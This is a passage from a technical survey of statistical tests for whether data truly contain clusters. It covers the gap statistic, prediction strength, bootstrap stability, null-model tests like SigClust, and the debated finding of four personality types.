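Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, generated 50 datasets with two long, thin clusters far apart. With the simple reference, the statistic never found two groups and usually returned three, four or six, but with the aligned box it found two every time. Software defaults differ. The function in R Documentation's *clusGap* uses an aligned box by default, while the one in R Documentation's *index.Gap* draws each column over its own range. The *clusGap* function also sums unsquared distances by default,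 whereas the 2001 paper used squared ones. An article that reports only "the gap statistic" therefore omits settings that can change the number of groups found.

The gap statistic can also miss clusters when it uses the aligned box. Tibshirani and Walther generated two parallel, elongated clusters side by side, about eight standard deviations of noise apart, and the statistic returned one group in all 50 datasets. W_k is smaller when groups are compact, and these groups were long compared with the distance between them.

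### Skew, unequal groups and many columns

Neither kind of box reproduces skew, so testing against skewed data requires a richer null model. Suppose 1,000 people have two unrelated, standardised scores, and the first has two equal humps six standard deviations apart. If the second score is evenly spread, the simple reference gives a Gap(2) − Gap(1) of about +0.07, and the statistic rejects one group. If the second score instead follows an exponential distribution, with most people near the bottom and a long tail above them, the tail roughly doubles the column's range. This lengthens the reference box, so splitting it in two reduces the spread within groups more. The difference drops to about −0.3, and the statistic misses the two humps. Even with a bell-shaped second score, the difference is about −0.2 and the statistic misses them.

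Small clusters are also hard to detect. With a single score, the centres of two equal groups must be about 3 standard deviations apart, but they must be nearly 6 apart if one group contains only a tenth of the people. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, showed this effect using 1,530 points in two groups with centres 5 standard deviations apart. The statistic detected both groups when one was four times as large as the other, but returned one group when it was eight times as large. The test could therefore miss a minority whose unusual values form a real cluster.

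With many columns, the gap statistic can also return too many groups. Mohajer and colleagues simulated two groups in 100 dimensions, and the statistic was wrong in all 1,000 datasets, returning ten or more groups in 995 of them. Distances between random points become nearly equal in so many dimensions, so each extra group reduces W_k by about the same amount in the real and the reference data. But W_k starts out smaller in the real data, so the same reduction lowers its logarithm more, and the gap keeps growing with k. Using W_k without the logarithm gave the right answer in all 1,000 datasets. However, that version did worse on overlapping groups and failed when one group was more than about twice the size of the other.

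This may explain why evaluations disagree about the direction of the gap statistic's errors. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026) cites a study in which the statistic greatly overestimated the number of clusters in cancer gene data, which have many columns. In *On Determining The Number Of Clusters*, Bies, Dabbs and Zou (2009) found that it returned too few groups, though less so as they added dimensions. But they never tested more groups than the data contained, so the statistic could not have overestimated. For a table of ten values and a few dozen countries, the statistic seems more likely to miss clusters than to find false ones if the analyst uses the aligned box. For a language model's internal activations, false clusters are a serious risk. Tibshirani and Walther point out that it isn't clear how to construct the aligned box when there are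 more columns than units. A table of 17 models' answers to 2,182 dilemmas would have this problem.

### The first peak or the highest

The selection rule stops at the first k that passes, even if the gap is much larger at a higher k. Bies and colleagues show a dataset with five visually obvious clusters. The gap dips slightly from k = 1 to k = 2 before rising to its highest value, so the rule returns one group. Utro (2011) describes a similar case in *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era*, using data from leukaemia patients with one of three known types of disease. The gap peaked first at one group and again at four.

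Some analysts choose the k with the largest gap instead of using the original rule. Pérez-Reche (2026) compared the two methods in *The elbow statistic*. On 100 datasets of evenly spread points in two dimensions, the original rule correctly returned one group 99 times, and the largest gap did so 11 times. In 20 dimensions, the original rule was correct 100 times and the largest gap 45 times. The largest gap did better on data with three overlapping groups in five dimensions, finding all three in 81 datasets, compared with 69 for the original rule.

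This advantage doesn't hold in general. With three tighter groups in five dimensions, the original rule was right 99 times and the largest gap 66 times. *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) likewise found that a one-standard-error rule beat the largest gap on bell-shaped clusters in 200 dimensions, by 70% to 41%. The original rule is the better choice for testing whether distinct groups exist, because the largest gap readily finds groups in data that have none. Publishing the whole curve still makes sense, because readers can then see a high second peak.

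### Prediction strength

Tibshirani and Walther proposed a different test, based on whether one half of the data predicts the groups in the other half. The analyst splits the units at random into a training half and a test half, and clusters each into k groups. The analyst then assigns every test unit to the nearest training centre and checks, for each test group, what share of its pairs the training centres keep together. The lowest share is the prediction strength:

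ps(k) = lowest value, over all test groups, of (pairs kept together / all pairs in the group)

The analyst averages this score over several random splits and chooses the largest k whose average is at least 0.8 or 0.9. A single group always scores 1, so the chosen k can be 1.

Tibshirani and Walther applied this test to data from 85 breast cancer patients, whom earlier researchers had sorted into at least four classes by gene activity. Cutting a hierarchical tree into two, three and four groups gave prediction strengths of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34, all well below the threshold. When they tested pairs of classes separately, one pair scored 0.92 and another 0.59.

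They also proved that, for well-separated round clusters of equal size in two or more dimensions, prediction strength approaches 1 at the true k and is at most about two thirds for any larger k. This is because a round cluster has no natural direction for a cut, so clustering the two halves of the data separately usually splits it in different ways.

The method can fail badly on a gradient, which has a natural direction. If a single bell curve is divided into two groups, the cut will fall near the mean in both halves of the data, and the two cuts get closer as the sample grows. The prediction strength is about 0.77 with 100 people in each half, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 10,000. With a large enough survey, two groups will therefore pass the test on a scale with only one hump, and with an even larger survey, three or four will pass.

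### Calinski-Harabasz and BIC

The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between groups, B_k, with the spread within them:

CH(k) = [B_k / (k − 1)] / [W_k / (n − k)]

The analyst picks the k with the highest index value. The formula divides by zero when k = 1. Replacing k − 1 with k would avoid that, but B₁ is zero, so one group would score 0, lower than every alternative. The index also works poorly on gradients. If n people are spread evenly along one score, its value is approximately (k + 1)(n − k), which rises until k is about half of n. Below that point, the analyst would always pick the largest k tried.

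The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, applies to mixture models. It balances fit against complexity:

BIC = p · ln n − 2 · ln L

where p is the number of parameters the software estimates, n is the number of units and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. The lowest value wins (some software reverses the signs). BIC can select one component, and with data from a single bell curve it usually will.

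Mixture models tend to split a skewed population even when BIC is used to choose the number of groups, and large surveys make this worse. Describing one score with two bell curves instead of one takes three more parameters. For the roughly 95,000 World Values Survey respondents whom Zhang and colleagues sorted into archetypes, the extra penalty is 3 × ln 95,000 = 34.4. BIC therefore favors two curves if the second improves the log-likelihood by more than 17.2 in total, or 0.00018 per person, and a skew too slight to notice in a histogram can produce that improvement.

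Bies and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem with X-means, which repeatedly splits k-means groups and uses BIC to decide which splits to keep. In one set of 50 datasets with 20 clusters each, it returned 20 clusters for 49 datasets and 447 for the other. They suspect BIC's assumption of bell-shaped clusters caused the error, because such errors were more common when points were spread evenly within each cluster.

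### What the benchmarks test

Tibshirani and Walther compared several of these methods on simulated data, using the scenarios from the 2001 gap statistic paper and adding harder ones. The table shows the number of datasets, out of 50, in which each method found the correct number of groups.

| Data | Gap, simple reference | Gap, aligned box | Calinski-Harabasz | Prediction strength (k-means) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
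| No clusters, 10 dimensions | 49 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Three separate groups, 2 dimensions | 49 | 48 | 50 | 49 |
| Four overlapping groups, 2 dimensions | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Two elongated groups, far apart | 0 | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| Two elongated groups, side by side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Three groups, 1,000 dimensions | 8 | not tested | 0 | 50 |

All the methods work when the groups are round and far apart. In the overlapping case, the centres of neighbouring groups were 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the population had four peaks, but the gap statistic almost always returned one group. Calinski-Harabasz was right most often in this case, although it returned seven or more groups in about half of the datasets. The clusterless data in the first row were evenly spread and uncorrelated, which survey answers rarely are. Such data are the easiest case for the gap statistic and for prediction strength.

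Other comparisons rank the methods differently. Bies and colleagues judged X-means and the related G-means better than the gap statistic on most of their data. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, test each merger in a dendrogram to decide where to cut it, and their method outperformed standard clustering with the gap statistic in simulations. *Evaluation of the number of clusters in a data set using p-values* (2026) compared a new index with the gap statistic and two versions of BIC, and called the gap statistic's results mediocre on some simulated bell-shaped clusters. Giancarlo and colleagues found that their fast approximation of the gap statistic predicted the number of classes in gene data far better than the original. However, for 2,329 DNA samples from 18 genes, the approximation's estimate never exceeded six groups.

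Kaczyńska, Marion and von Sachs, in *Comparison of Cluster Validity Indices and Decision Rules*, tested seven indices for choosing the number of groups, k, and found that the results depended heavily on the rule used to choose k from an index. Choosing the k with the biggest improvement over k − 1 generally worked better than each index's original rule. When the true partition was among the candidates, this approach picked it in 48.3% of datasets with the gap statistic and 41.9% with the silhouette. Hartigan's rule, an older index, did best, at 63.3% with a similar change in how k was chosen.

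These rankings are of limited use for deciding whether values form clusters at all. Every dataset that Bies and colleagues generated had at least two clusters, and Kaczyńska and colleagues only considered partitions into two or more groups. A method that always finds clusters can still rank highly in such comparisons. Calinski-Harabasz came first in a well-known 1985 comparison of 30 indices, which used distinct, non-overlapping clusters, but it selected two groups in all 50 of Tibshirani and Walther's datasets that had no clusters.

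## Bootstrap stability: whether the groups return in resampled data

Prediction strength measures whether one half of the data predicts the groups in the other half. Stability methods extend this idea by clustering many altered copies of the data and recording how often each group returns. A group that returns in nearly every copy is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. This doesn't show that the group is real, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does.

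### Hennig's bootstrap for single groups

Hennig's *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007) scores each group separately, because one partition can contain both very stable and very unstable groups. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cluster the original data.
2. Draw units at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original data. On average, about 37% of the units are missing from such a bootstrap sample, and others appear more than once.
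3. Cluster the sample with the same method and settings.
4. Compare each original group, reduced to the members present in the sample, with every new group. Keep the highest value of the Jaccard index:

   J(A, B) = (units in both A and B) / (units in A or B or both)

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 100 times, and average each group's values.

Suppose a sample contains 20 members of an original group, and the most similar new group also has 20 members. If the new group has 16 of the original members and 4 others, a fifth of the original members have been replaced. The union of the two groups has 24 members, so the index is 16/24 = 0.67.

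R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, which Hennig wrote, gives these guidelines for the average:

| Average Jaccard index | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | there may be a pattern, but its exact members are highly doubtful |
| below 0.6 | not to be trusted |

The software also counts how often a group "dissolves", meaning that its best match in a sample scores 0.5 or less. A match above 0.5 is unambiguous because the original group then contains more than half of the new group's members, and two separate original groups can't both do that.

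Yu, Chapman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bootstrapping estimates of stability for clusters, observations and model selection* that scoring a group by its best match can overstate its stability. If a group of 60 units splits into groups of 40 and 20, its best match scores 40/60 = 0.67, and the other 20 units have no further effect on the score. Yu and colleagues instead score each unit by comparing its old group with its new one. The 40 units then score 0.67 and the other 20 score 0.33, for an average of 0.56, which is below Hennig's limit for trusting a group. When the units are countries, their individual scores also show which ones keep changing groups.

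### Comparing pairs of subsamples

Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon, in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, compare altered copies of the data with each other instead of with the original groups. For each k, they draw two random subsamples without replacement, cluster both, and compare the partitions on the units that the subsamples share. They repeat this for 100 pairs of subsamples. Their similarity score is

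(pairs of units together in both partitions) / √(pairs together in one × pairs together in the other)

The method uses the whole distribution of scores because the average was insufficient in several cases. The chosen k is the largest for which most scores are still close to 1. On 208 yeast genes from five functional classes, the scores stayed high up to four groups and then spread out. The four groups, which left out one isolated gene, matched the classes well, except that two overlapping classes shared a group.

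Subsamples that are too small may miss some clusters altogether, but if they contain nearly all the data, every partition looks stable. In *Clustering stability*, an overview of the theory, von Luxburg (2010) calls this trade-off hard to quantify in practice.

Ben-Hur and colleagues also tried the method on 208 points spread evenly through a cube. The scores varied widely for every k, and the method correctly returned one group. But a cube is an easy case because, like a round cluster and unlike an elongated cloud, it has no single natural direction for a cut.

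### Support for the branches of a tree

Stability scores for dendrograms come from biology, where Joseph Felsenstein proposed them for evolutionary trees in 1985. A mailing-list answer, *Cluster analysis and bootstraps*, summarises the usual procedure. The analyst keeps all the units, repeatedly resamples the columns of the table, builds a new tree from each resample, and reports the percentage of trees that contain a given branch. For a tree of countries, a support value of 84% means that a set of countries formed its own branch in 84% of the trees.

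This percentage is a biased measure of how strongly the data support a branch. The multiscale bootstrap corrects it by also drawing fewer and more columns than the table contains. Let r be the number of columns drawn divided by the real number, and z(r) the point on a standard bell curve that has the branch's support at r to its right. The software then fits

z(r) = v√r + c/√r

where v reflects how clearly the data favour the branch and c is the source of the bias. The ordinary support value is 1 − Φ(v + c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The corrected value is 1 − Φ(v − c). With v = −1.3 and c = 0.3, support rises from 84% to 95%.

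A corrected value of 95% is evidence that the branch would remain if the study had many more columns of the same kind, but not that there is a gap between the groups. With unlimited columns, the distances between countries converge and the tree stops changing. Unless there are ties, every branch of that tree has support close to 100%, even if the countries are spread along a gradient.

### What the analyst resamples

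These methods resample different parts of the data, and each choice tests a different claim.

| Resampled | Question |
|---|---|
| Respondents within each country | Would other people from the same countries have produced the same groups of countries? |
| Countries | Do the groups depend on which countries are in the study? |
| Survey items | Do the groups depend on which questions the survey asked? |
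| Prompts and random seeds | Would a language model stay in its group if researchers worded the questions differently or ran it again? |

To resample respondents within countries, the analyst redraws each country's respondents, recomputes its averages and clusters the countries again. Suppose 1,500 randomly chosen people in a country answer an item with a standard deviation of 1.40. The country's average then has a standard error of 0.036. If that average lies 0.05 above the border between two groups, it falls below the border in about 8% of resamples. With 150 respondents, it does so in 33%.

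Large surveys therefore make this test fairly easy to pass, and a country grouping that fails it has a serious problem. The big value surveys publish individual answers, so most studies that group countries could run the test, but few seem to do anything similar. Ullmann and colleagues report that researchers in fields such as market research and social science only occasionally use separate validation data.

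Resampling countries is a harsher test because each bootstrap sample leaves many of them out. A sample of the 62 GLOBE societies contains about 39 different ones, and a sample of 17 language models contains about 11. The population that the sample represents is also less clear, because nobody drew the 62 societies at random from a larger set. For fixed units like these, Ullmann and colleagues recommend keeping the units and changing the columns.

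But resampling columns can also cause problems. Drawing 21 items with replacement from the Human Values Scale leaves out both items for a given two-item value 12% of the time, and a resample is missing about one of the ten values on average. Low stability may then show only that the groups depend on having all ten values. An analyst can avoid this by drawing items separately within each value, although each value has only two or three items to draw from.

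When the units are people, as in studies of raters, resampling respondents and resampling units are the same. They differ when the units are countries or models, so researchers who report that the groups are "stable under the bootstrap" need to say what they resampled.

### Stable groups in data without clusters

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, proves a more basic limit of stability for methods that minimise a quantity such as the sum of squared distances in k-means. The paper defines instability as the average distance between the partitions obtained from two independent samples of the same size. If a single partition of the population is best for a given k, instability falls to zero as the samples grow, whether or not the population has clusters. This happens because the best partition of a large sample is close to the best partition of the population,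 so the partitions of two large samples are also close to each other.

For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best k-means partition cuts the range into k equal intervals. This partition is unique, so k-means is stable for any k, even though the data have no clusters.

Groups at a wrong k are usually unstable only when two or more partitions fit the population equally well. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with scores spread evenly over two separate ranges, 0 to 4 and 12 to 16. If each range holds exactly half of the population, a partition into three groups can split either range equally well, so the result varies from sample to sample. If one range holds slightly more than half, splitting that range is better, and three groups become stable in large samples. If the ranges hold 49% and 51% of the population, k-means would split the smaller one in about a third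 of samples of 1,000 people, a tenth of samples of 10,000 and almost no samples of 100,000. Three groups can therefore look stable in a large enough survey even though the population has only two clusters.

How quickly stability rises depends on how many units lie near the borders between groups. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that the share of units in a narrow band around the borders puts an upper limit on instability. Highly unstable partitions therefore tend to have borders in dense regions. Their counterexamples show that stable partitions can have such borders too, but von Luxburg considers these examples rather artificial and expects stable partitions to have borders in sparse regions in practice.

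That expectation is too optimistic for gradients in large surveys. When k-means splits a single bell curve in two, it cuts through the densest region, but the position of the cut varies between samples by only about 1.66/√n standard deviations, where n is the number of people. The average Jaccard index is roughly 1 − 1.06/√n, which is about 0.90 with 100 people, 0.97 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 10,000. All of these values count as highly stable under Hennig's guidelines.

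A DataScience+ simulation with several columns found the same result. It generated 20 datasets with the same size and correlations as the coffee ratings, which vary along one gradient, drawing each dataset from a single bell-shaped cloud. It did the same for body measurements of penguins from three species, where real groups exist.

| Data, divided into three groups | Average Jaccard index | Range in 20 clusterless datasets |
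|---|---|---|
| Coffee ratings | 0.963 | 0.911 to 0.977 |
| Penguin measurements | 0.965 | 0.82 to 0.956 |

The real penguin species score only 0.002 higher than the arbitrary cuts through the coffee ratings, so a fixed threshold of 0.85 is useless here. The penguins do score higher than all 20 of their own no-cluster null datasets, but by only 0.009.

Not every dataset without clusters produces high stability. *Omada*, a paper on a tool for clustering gene activity, reports an average stability of 45% and a maximum of 55% for simulated patients who all belong to one class. This is probably because those data, like the cube, had no dominant direction. Uncentred ratings of values usually have one, as in Borg and Bardi's samples, so a stable cut across it is likely whether or not there are clusters.

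Using stability to choose k is also a problem because the scores change with k even in featureless data. Von Luxburg shows that raw instability rises with k, which favours small numbers of groups. *M3C* found the opposite bias in consensus clustering, which clusters many resamples and records how often each pair of units shares a group. On simulated data without clusters, the method's usual score kept improving up to ten groups, the largest number tried.

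Von Luxburg is still cautiously optimistic about using stability to choose k. She argues that the theorem describes an ideal version of k-means that always finds the best partition, whereas the real program starts from random centres and can get stuck in a worse one. If the data come from two well-separated bell curves and k-means is run with three groups and suitably chosen starting centres, about half the runs split one curve and half split the other. The runs agree when there are two groups, so the disagreement with three is a sign that one group is unnecessary.

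This defence applies to data with a few compact, well-separated clusters, so it assumes what a study of values has to establish. It also depends on imperfect optimisation, so the usual remedy of using many starting points removes much of the warning. A single start isn't a good alternative. With one start per resample, the default in Hennig's software, the penguins' average in the DataScience+ simulation ranged from about 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the random seed. In some of those runs, an analyst would have wrongly doubted that the three species form real clusters.

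### Real groups that are unstable

Small groups can also fail even when they are real. Suppose five of 62 countries form a cluster well apart from the others. In about a quarter of bootstrap samples, two or fewer of the five are present. If the program then merges those present with a neighbouring group of, say, 13 countries, the Jaccard index is at most 2/15 = 0.13. Even if the cluster returns perfectly in all other samples, its average Jaccard index is only about 0.77. Another source of error, such as noisy country averages, would push it below 0.75.

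More data of the same kind may not be available, since the number of countries is limited. Höppner and Böttcher (2007), in *Matching Partitions over Time to Reliably Capture Local Clusters in Noisy Domains*, address a similar problem in business data, where small real clusters are hard to tell apart from chance accumulations of points. They use the time at which the data arose to detect clusters more reliably. A value survey with several waves allows a similar check. If the same five countries stand apart in every wave, they are a better candidate for a cluster than their bootstrap average suggests.

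Low stability therefore doesn't prove that a group is unreal, but researchers shouldn't rely on the group's exact membership, for example in a table that assigns each country to a named group. The cause may be too large a k, a tie between two partitions, a poor run of the algorithm, or too few units. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to check which units move and where they go.

If the groups are highly stable, researchers can say that the same method would probably return much the same groups if they redrew whatever they resampled. That may be enough for a practical division, such as assigning raters to four panels. But stability doesn't by itself show that true groups exist, because people at the same end of a gradient also end up together in nearly every resample. Some descriptions of the method suggest that it does. *Bootstrapping Cluster Analysis Solutions with the R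 package ClusBoot*, for example, treats units that group together only by chance as a sign that true groups are lacking, so readers may take repeated grouping as a sign that true groups exist.

### Replication in separate studies

Resampling can't reveal errors that affect the whole dataset, such as a mistranslated question or an unusual way of recruiting people, so researchers need a second study to find them. Ullmann and colleagues reserve the word "replication" for tests on newly collected data, and distinguish two ways to use such data. Researchers can cluster the new data with the same method and compare the new groups with the old ones, or they can assign the new units to the old groups and check whether the groups have the same properties as before. Researchers who do both can also test membership by comparing the new units' labels from the old groups with their labels from the new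 clustering.

An early study of this kind, by Rogers and Linden in 1973, grouped female college students by personality. Researchers who split one dataset instead must choose the method and the number of groups using only one half. Ullmann and colleagues found that many studies make these choices on the full data and split it afterwards, which biases the test towards success. Even in a properly run test, results are normally somewhat worse on the new data, because the analyst picked the method that looked best on the old data.

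Masoero, Thomas and colleagues developed the membership test for collections of studies in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022), with cancer subtypes as their main example. They warn that groups can be highly stable within each study and still not appear in other studies, because studies differ in design and instruments. The result can also depend on the direction of the comparison.

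For example, suppose a second study collects the ratings of tradition with humps at 25 and 75, but recruits only people from the upper hump. The first study's border at 50 puts all of them in one group, whereas clustering the second study's data splits them at 75, so the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is 0. Applying the border at 75 to the first study gives an index of 0.25. Both values are low because the second sample contains only one of the first study's clusters, even though those clusters are real.

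Two studies of the same gradient can agree almost perfectly if their populations are alike. Comparing populations with different averages is more revealing. Suppose ratings form one hump with a standard deviation of 20, centred on 50 in the first country and on 60 in the second. K-means cuts each hump at its mean, so the border moves from 50 to 60. About 19% of people in the second country are labelled differently under the two borders, and the adjusted Rand index is only 0.38. Now suppose both countries have the two humps at 25 and 75, but 70% of people in the second country belong to the upper one. The second country's average is again 60, but the border stays at 50 and the index is close to 1.

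## Comparison with data that contain no clusters

In the stability simulation, the coffees and the penguins both scored about 0.96. Only the comparison with simulated datasets without clusters showed that this score was little evidence of clusters by itself. An analyst can make the same comparison with any score. The gap statistic is a simple version that uses evenly spread points as the simulated data. The hard part is deciding which features the simulated data should share with the real data.

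### The parametric bootstrap test

Hennig and Lin describe a general procedure, which they call a parametric bootstrap test:

1. Choose a clustering method and a score for its partitions, such as the average silhouette. Compute the score V_k of the real data for each number of groups k.
2. Write down a model without clusters (a no-cluster null) that keeps features such as correlations and skew, and estimate its parameters from the real data.
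3. Draw m datasets of the same size from this model.
4. Cluster each simulated dataset in the same way and compute the same score for each k.
5. For each k, compute

   p_k = (number of simulated datasets that score V_k or higher + 1) / (m + 1)

A small p_k means that data without clusters rarely score as well as the real data. With 500 simulated datasets, the smallest possible p_k is 1/501, or about 0.002. The ordinary bootstrap can't replace the model in step 2, because a dataset redrawn from the real units would contain the same clusters.

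Testing many values of k makes it more likely that at least one p_k is low by chance. Hennig and Lin therefore average p_k over all k and count how many simulated datasets have an average at least as low. To choose k, they subtract the mean simulated score at each k from V_k, divide by the standard deviation of the simulated scores, and pick the k with the highest result.

They applied this to the data on savings, income, education and occupation, with two to ten groups. The raw silhouette was highest for two groups, but the simulated data scored about as high. For most other numbers of groups, the real data scored clearly higher than the simulated data, and the overall p-value was 1/501. The adjusted score was almost the same for eight groups (4.481) and three (4.476), so the test rejects the model without clusters but gives little evidence about how many social classes there are.

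Even this result depends on a judgement about what counts as a cluster. Of the 17,430 people, 7,434 had no savings. Hennig and Lin included this spike at zero in the null model because they thought many people would spend everything they had even in a classless society. Someone who considers people without savings a class would leave the spike out and find stronger evidence of clusters.

Their second example concerns the daily methadone doses of 314 patients over 180 days. Doses mostly change on weekly prescription days, and the null model reproduces this pattern. Hennig and Lin scored the groups by prediction strength. With average and complete linkage, the real data scored below the mean for the simulated data. A third method, related to k-means, scored higher on the real data than on the simulations for five to ten groups, and a researcher who reported only those numbers of groups could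 have claimed to find types of patient. But over the full range of two to twenty groups, the method's p-value was 0.475.

### What each null can rule out

Researchers use very different nulls, and rejecting some of them proves little. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the most demanding.

| Null | What it keeps | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | the data and the group sizes | the groups differ in their scores |
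| Shuffled columns | each column's distribution | the columns are related |
| Uniform | each column's range | the data are not evenly spread over a box |
| One normal distribution | averages, variances and correlations | the data are not one bell-shaped cloud |
| One skewed or ordinal hump | also skew and the steps of the answer scale | skew, coarse answers and simple correlations don't explain the groups |
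| Geographic gradient | the resemblance between neighbours | values change more abruptly somewhere than distance explains |
| Family tree | the resemblance between relatives | some branch has moved further than ordinary drift explains |

Random labels are a useless comparison for groups that an algorithm has formed from the same scores. The two halves of a bell curve have an average silhouette of 0.55, compared with about 0 for random halves, even though a bell curve contains no clusters. The comparison makes more sense for labels that don't come from the scores, such as continents, or for agreement with an older grouping, as in the Moral Machine, a survey of dilemmas for self-driving cars. But continents can also differ on average when values vary along a gradient rather than forming clusters.

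To shuffle columns, the analyst reorders the scores within each column separately, so that one person's score for tradition ends up next to another's score for power. This removes the correlations between columns, so a single cloud of correlated scores can look clustered when compared with the shuffled data. Suppose five scores follow a single bell-shaped distribution and every pair correlates at just 0.2. At the point 0.7 standard deviations above average on all five scores, the original data are twice as dense as the shuffled data.

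Shuffling can also hide real clusters. The ratings of tradition with humps at 25 and 75 keep both humps when the column is shuffled, so a test on that column alone could never reject the hypothesis that there are no clusters. The ranking in the table is therefore only approximate.

If the box for the uniform null ignores correlations, a single elongated cloud can lead the test to reject the null. The gap statistic has the same problem.

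### SigClust and the single normal distribution

SigClust, a test from 2008 by Liu, Hayes, Nobel and Marron, keeps the correlations. It divides the data into two groups with k-means and computes the cluster index

CI = W₂ / W₁

where W₂ and W₁ are the spread within groups for two groups and for one, as in the gap statistic. The software then draws datasets from one normal distribution with the data's estimated variances and correlations, splits each in two, and counts how often their index is as low as the real one.

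If value ratings formed a single bell-shaped cloud and were as correlated as those in Borg and Bardi's samples, their index would be between about 0.71 and 0.83, so an index in that range is not evidence of clusters.

Rotating or shifting all the data together doesn't change the index, so the simulation needs only the variances along the principal components. These are hard to estimate when the table has more columns than rows, and *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) treats estimating them better as the key to improving the test.

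*Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) adds that SigClust is strictly valid only if the analyst clusters the real and simulated data by the same procedure. For example, if k-means has 100 random starts on the real data but only one on each simulated dataset, the extra starts alone will tend to produce tighter groups in the real data.

A dendrogram needs many such tests. A tree of 62 countries has 61 mergers, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance if all the nulls were true. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) extends the approach to trees with a sequence of tests that limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole tree.

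An analyst can also test for clusters without forming any groups. Masoero and colleagues describe a method that measures the distance from each unit to its nearest neighbour and compares the distribution of these distances with that in simulated data. The analyst doesn't have to choose an algorithm or k. But a few outliers also change the distances, so a rejection is weaker evidence of clusters than a rejection by SigClust.

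Some well-known groupings also appear in simulated data that contain no clusters. Personality researchers have long reported three types of people: resilient, overcontrolled and undercontrolled. K-means, hierarchical clustering and mixture models all produce roughly these three types from simulated people whose traits follow a single normal distribution with the usual correlations.

### Skewed answers and coarse scales

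A rejection by SigClust shows that the data don't follow a normal distribution, and survey answers almost never do. A single score with an exponential distribution, which has one hump at the bottom and a long tail, has a cluster index of 0.352, slightly below the 0.363 of a normal distribution. A typical sample of about 2,600 respondents is enough to make that difference significant at the 5% level. Coarse answers lower the index much more. The answers to one yes/no question form two groups with no spread within either group, so the index is 0.

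Hennig and Lin's null model for social class data deals with both problems. They first draw correlated scores from a normal distribution, then stretch each column or cut it into categories to match the distribution of the real one. If 10% of respondents chose the lowest answer, the lowest 10% of the simulated scores become that answer. For continuous columns such as income, they smooth the observed distribution until it has only one peak, because an exact copy would reproduce any gaps between clusters.

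They copy the distribution of ordinal answers exactly because, they reason, the distance between two answer categories has no definite size, so a rarely chosen category isn't a gap. This limits what the test can detect in value surveys. If most people choose 2 or 5 on a six-point scale and few choose 3 or 4, the simulated data will show the same pattern, so the pattern can't count as evidence of two groups.

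Rejecting this null means that correlations, skew and coarse answers together don't reproduce the observed score. That is much better evidence of clusters than the earlier rejections, but a curved gradient could also lead to a rejection. People's priorities might vary gradually from one set through a second to a third, without any gap, and a stretched bell-shaped cloud would not fit them well. After a rejection, the analyst still has to look for a thinly populated region between the groups.

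### The case of the four personality types

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Gerlach, Farb and colleagues (2018) claimed in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* that there are also at least four distinct types of people. They had data from more than 1.5 million respondents in four datasets. Unusually, they compared their candidate clusters with null data, which contain no clusters, and discarded most of the candidates as a result.

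In one dataset, 145,388 people answered 300 questions, and the researchers reduced the answers to five trait scores. The best mixture model had 13 components. The study's code, amarallab's *Personality Types*, tests each component by comparing the density of real respondents at its centre with the density of randomised data there. It reports a p-value and the ratio of the two densities. The randomised data keep the distribution of each trait but make the traits independent, so this is the shuffled-columns null.

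Nine of the 13 components failed. Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On “New” Personality Types*, list the average scores of the remaining four, in standard deviations from the mean:

| Type | Average trait scores |
|---|---|
| Average | within 0.60 of the mean on all five traits |
| Role model | neuroticism −0.70, conscientiousness +0.78, agreeableness +0.62, extraversion +0.52 |
| Reserved | openness −0.77, neuroticism −0.54 |
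| Self-centred | extraversion +0.70, openness −0.75, agreeableness −0.56, conscientiousness −0.44 |

Two of the types appeared fairly consistently in all four datasets, and the other two in only three. The centres of all four types lie within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait, and Ones and Wiernik object that the types overlap too much to be discrete. *Personality types revisited*, a later review, points out that two of the four types had profiles that no earlier study had found.

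In a 2019 critique, Freudenstein, Strauch, Mussel and Ziegler reanalysed the dataset with 300 questions and found that only 42% of respondents belonged to one of the four types. According to Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour*, they urged practitioners to keep using traits. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), Gerlach's team shared the concern about using the types in assessments too early but maintained that the findings were valid. They quoted the critics as agreeing that the analyses "reveal four meaningful types". The reply seems a fair answer to the 42% figure, since clusters don't have to include everybody, but it doesn't address whether this null was strong enough to establish types.

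In a commentary on the 2018 study, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) showed that this comparison can find clusters in data that contain none. They simulated two traits from a single skewed distribution with one peak and ran the same analysis. The best mixture model had seven components, three of which passed as "meaningful clusters". These three contained 45.5% of the simulated people, close to the 42% in the real data. The false clusters appeared only when the traits were both skewed and dependent on each other, because the null data keep the skew but remove the dependence. The real trait scores had both features, though the commentary did not measure how much they contributed to the four types.

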